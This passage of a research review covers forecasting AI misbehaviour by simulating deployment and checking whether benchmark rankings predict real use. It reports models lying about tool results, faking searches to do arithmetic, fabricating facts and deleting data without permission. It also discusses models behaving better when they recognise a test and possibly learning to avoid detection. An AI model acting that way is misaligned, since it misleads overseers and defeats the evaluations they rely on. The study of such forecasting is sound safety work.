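4. Have another model grade each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
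5. After release, grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The simulation covers a single reply, because simulating several turns did not improve the estimates much in early trials. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in the versions that reason before answering. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a tool. The sample leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

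### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasting whether a fault will become more or less common means ranking the old model against the new one. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), 13 of the rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so for 7.

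Only one method was right on five of the 13 changes, and each time it was the simulation. In three of those five, the difficult prompts produced a tie because no model failed their extremism test. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers revised them after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. For that release, the simulation got all four large changes right and the difficult prompts got two right.

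In one of the other misses, the ranking of two models depended on the input distribution. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on prompts about violent wrongdoing that OpenAI had selected for difficulty rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate of such failures in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

The forecast rates also correlated strongly with the actual rates, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs (20 faults in each of three releases). A high correlation is easy to get here, because some faults are far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

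| Fault, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did not clearly improve on repeating the old rates. It came closer for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average log score was slightly worse, and a one-sided test for an improvement gave p = 0.66. Most rates had changed little, so "no change" was a good forecast. Among the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error for eight.

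The log score gives more weight to errors on common faults. It penalizes a 2.5-fold error in the rate of fabricated facts more than a 21-fold error in the rate of calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues say they care more about large multiplicative errors than about absolute ones, but they chose the log score for the formal tests because it suits counts of rare events.

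The p-value for the blind forecasts was 0.20 until the researchers noticed that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268. The mistake had made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. Another correction, also made after the outcomes were known, strengthened the difficult-prompt baseline and raised the simulation's p-value against it from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say that nobody should treat the 0.047 as confirmatory.

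### Old prefixes or an unrealistic environment

Write $r(5.4)$ for a fault's rate when people use GPT-5.4, and $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for its rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The factor $r(5.4\to5.2)/r(5.4\to5.4)$ compares old and new prefixes in the same simulator, so it measures the shift in what people ask. The remaining factor compares simulated and real replies to the same traffic, so it measures how faithful the simulator is. The two can cancel, making a forecast exactly right by accident, as when old prefixes halve a rate and the simulator doubles it.

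The largest errors came mostly from the simulator rather than from the change in users' requests. With a perfect simulator, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that they generated the replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, and they have since changed it. This kind of error is not covariate shift, because the same visible conversation leads to different replies, and no weighting of the prefixes would remove it.

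The prefixes still matter. A typical fault's rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions during that time may explain some of this. Using only the most recent conversations would probably reduce the error.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on a later family of models, describes a way to cancel some of the simulator's error. Its forecasts for the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compare $r(5.6\to5.5)$ with $r(5.5\to5.5)$. If the simulator inflates both models' rates by the same factor, their ratio is unaffected, just as the unknown entropy cancels when comparing two models' log scores. But the factor can differ between models. For example, an unrealistic simulated browser would distort the rates more for a model that misuses the browser than for one that doesn't.

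In a simulation of GPT-5.5's own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The team could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation software too much since making them. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are therefore the only blind set with a published outcome.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Replaying its work is harder because each step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. So Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and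 read-only access to outside services.

To test the realism, they showed a model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The model mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42%. That simulation predicted that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use showed an increase of similar size. This is encouraging evidence about ranking agents, but it covers only one pair of models inside one company.

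### Ranking models on public conversations

People outside OpenAI don't have ChatGPT's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their conversations in return for free use of older models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could stand in for private data. They had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations. For each fault, they ranked the models by how often it appeared in the WildChat replies, and again by how often it appeared in real use.

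The rank correlation between the two orders averaged 0.57 over 18 faults. For comparison, swapping the best and third-best of five models gives a correlation of 0.6. The correlation for a single fault would have to reach 0.9 to be significant at the 5% level, so the evidence comes from pooling the faults. The pooled result would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.00002). Williams and colleagues made a similar check on three of the models. WildChat identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

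Errors in the *rates* were about 37 times as large for six faults that arise mainly in agentic work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, as for the other faults. WildChat contains little agentic work. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations, the user wrote at most twice, and 3% contained only a greeting. Large errors in the rates don't necessarily change a ranking, since they could inflate every model's rate alike. But the average of 0.57 includes both groups of faults, so it is weak support for ranking agents on chat data.

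Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 to flag any behaviour it judged misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This is odd because the WildChat prompts are ordinary and rather dated, while Petri tests for deception and attempts to escape oversight.

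Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations and don't choose between them. Ordinary conversations may carry a broad signal of safety that also predicts behaviour when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common failings, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious ones. Ranking the models on Petri's most serious failures alone would help show which explanation is right.

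The high rank correlation could also arise because both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time. A shared trend can produce a high correlation even if the methods disagree about models of the same age. This was also a comparison of one test with another, and nobody checked either ranking against the other companies' real traffic.

### Judging agent leaderboards by predictive validity

A leaderboard ranks agents by their average score on a fixed set of tasks. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that it should instead reflect *predictive validity*, their term for rank transfer, here the correlation between agents' ranks on the benchmark and on other cases. The proposal, which concerns agents for industrial maintenance, would measure it under three shifts of increasing strength:

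- *Held-out scenarios* come from a random split of the same benchmark.
- *Cross-subset transfer* ranks agents on some types of equipment, such as chillers, and tests the ranking on another, such as hydraulic pumps.
- *Adversarial perturbation* rewords the requests without changing their meaning, for example by renaming a machine or adding irrelevant details.

A correlation describes a whole leaderboard, so ranking individual agents takes a different formula. For an agent $c$, the proposed score is

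$$PV(c) = \alpha\bar Y_c - \beta\sigma_c - \gamma\,IQR_c,$$

where $\bar Y_c$ is the agent's average score, $\sigma_c$ is how much its rank varies across the shifts, and $IQR_c$ is the spread of its scores across scenarios. The weights are still open. As written, the formula penalises an agent that climbs from tenth place to first on new equipment as much as one that falls from first to tenth, which a buyer might not want.

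The paper reports no new experiment. Its main evidence about rankings is a competition with 149 registered teams, described in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026). Teams saw their scores on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios involving new types of equipment. The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 for the 20 entries that improved an agent's planning and −0.13 for the 13 that improved how the agent carried out a plan.

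The negative figure is weak evidence that rankings fail to transfer, because its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. With 11 scenarios, the score of an agent that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and the 13 entries had only five different public scores. Such a ranking would be unstable even if the hidden scenarios had come from the same equipment as the public ones. All the entries also used the same language model, so the competition ranked only the software around it.

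Noise also affects the proposal's conditions for success. One condition is that the rank correlation should be below 0.85 under at least two of the three shifts, since otherwise rankings transfer well and there is no problem to solve. But rankings from two random halves of a small benchmark can easily correlate at less than 0.85, so the threshold would need to be compared with the correlation expected from noise alone, without any shift.

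Patel and El Maghraoui's team also cites correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six agent benchmarks, and a benchmark on which an agent's success rate fell from 84% on bearings to 43% on motors. That drop doesn't show that another agent would have done better on motors. The team acknowledges that it has no data linking any of these rankings to real outcomes, such as how often human operators overrule an agent.

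### Benchmark rank and results in use

One independent study looked at real outcomes. On 12 June 2026, a US export directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for 19 days. Most of the programmers who had been using it switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 of them on GitHub, where programmers propose changes to code and someone then accepts (*merges*) or rejects them. Hua used a control group of 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5 to subtract changes that affected everyone on the same days.

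Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposals merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Hua also studied five upgrades to newer models. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points on average, with an interval from −1.9 to 0.2. Developers who upgraded didn't get significantly more proposals merged per week than those who didn't.

These results don't show that the benchmark ranked the models wrongly, because merges are a coarse measure of quality. In a sample of about 2,000 proposals, the developers who submitted them merged 95% themselves. The Fable 5 users already had 92.7% of their proposals merged before its release, so even a perfect model could have added only 7.3 points. Developers may also have given the better model harder work. But automated checks don't depend on the developer's approval, and the share of proposals that failed one didn't fall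 after the upgrades either, so an 11-point lead on a benchmark evidently doesn't guarantee a visible gain in use.

Other studies compare benchmark rankings with users' preferences, and the two agree more when the benchmark is closer to how the models are used. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that, for models that answer in Basque, average scores on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with users' preferences. Spanish benchmarks had no correlation on average, and some English and Spanish benchmarks had large negative correlations, because training a model on Basque made it worse at other languages.

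*TRUEBench* (2025), a benchmark of office-style requests, produced a ranking of models that correlated above 0.9 with two tests of expert knowledge but only 0.74 with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers. *Copilot Arena* (2025), which collected programmers' choices between suggestions in their own editors, found that preferences were fairly stable across programming languages but differed sharply between kinds of task. A ranking averaged over all programmers may therefore be wrong for a team that mostly does one kind of work.

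A single test gives less direct evidence of how models rank in use. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models typically moved six or seven places between commonsense benchmarks and other language tasks, and the top three seldom matched. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) offers a partial remedy by reweighting a benchmark's questions until its ranking matches a given order of preference. The new weights carried over to larger models. But the preferences came from reward models, so the experiments don't show whether the method can reproduce the preferences of actual users.

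### When a model recognises a test

A test can also differ from real use because it looks like a test. If a model behaves better when it detects one, its test results may not predict its behaviour in use. Suppose Model A misbehaves in 1% of all cases, while Model B misbehaves in 0.2% of cases that it takes for tests and 2% of all others. If B recognises 99% of test cases, its measured rate is about 0.2% and it ranks first. If only 5% of real requests look like tests to B, its rate in use is about 1.9%, almost twice A's. Adding more test cases would make the 0.2% estimate more precise but would not correct the ranking.

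Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 recognises tests by asking it to sort its own conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of conventional test cases as tests, but 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 62% and 76% of cases in two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour.

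A model that can spot a test when asked may still not act on it. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions, and they may not matter much in a test of mathematics. The experiment also used GPT-5.2's own past conversations, so it couldn't show whether a new model would notice that an older one had written the earlier replies. OpenAI's later results are reassuring on this point, because reasoning about grading was also very rare when GPT-5.6 Sol continued other models' conversations.

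These measurements rely on the model writing such thoughts down. METR (2026), an independent tester of AI models, observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning a good deal about its test environment. It warned that if future models show far fewer bad tendencies, that could be cause for *more* concern, because they may have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, conventional tests before release can't establish whether they have without deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

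### New uses and rare failures

Replayed conversations contain only what people asked an earlier model. If a new model can control a computer and the old one couldn't, the replayed prefixes will contain no requests for that, and the problem of missing support returns. The successful forecasts covered successive versions of one product, and Williams and colleagues caution against relying on such forecasts after a large change in what a model can do.

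Almost all the evidence that simulation predicts real behaviour also comes from OpenAI, which supplied the traffic, the models and the graders. Using the same grader before and after release makes the rates comparable, but a fault the grader misses both times will look like an accurate forecast of zero. Outsiders can repeat the WildChat tests, but they can't check the rates measured after release.

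Measuring rare failures takes very large samples. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a practical floor of about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Ranking two models on such failures takes even more data. If one model fails at rate $p$ and the other at $2p$, their failure counts over $N$ replies each differ by $Np$ on average, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{3Np}$. The difference reaches two standard errors when $Np = 12$. That takes 1.2 million replies from each model if $p$ is one in 100,000, and 120 million if $p$ is one in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky prefixes and then correcting the rates for it. This would take fewer replies, but someone would again have to know which requests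 are risky.
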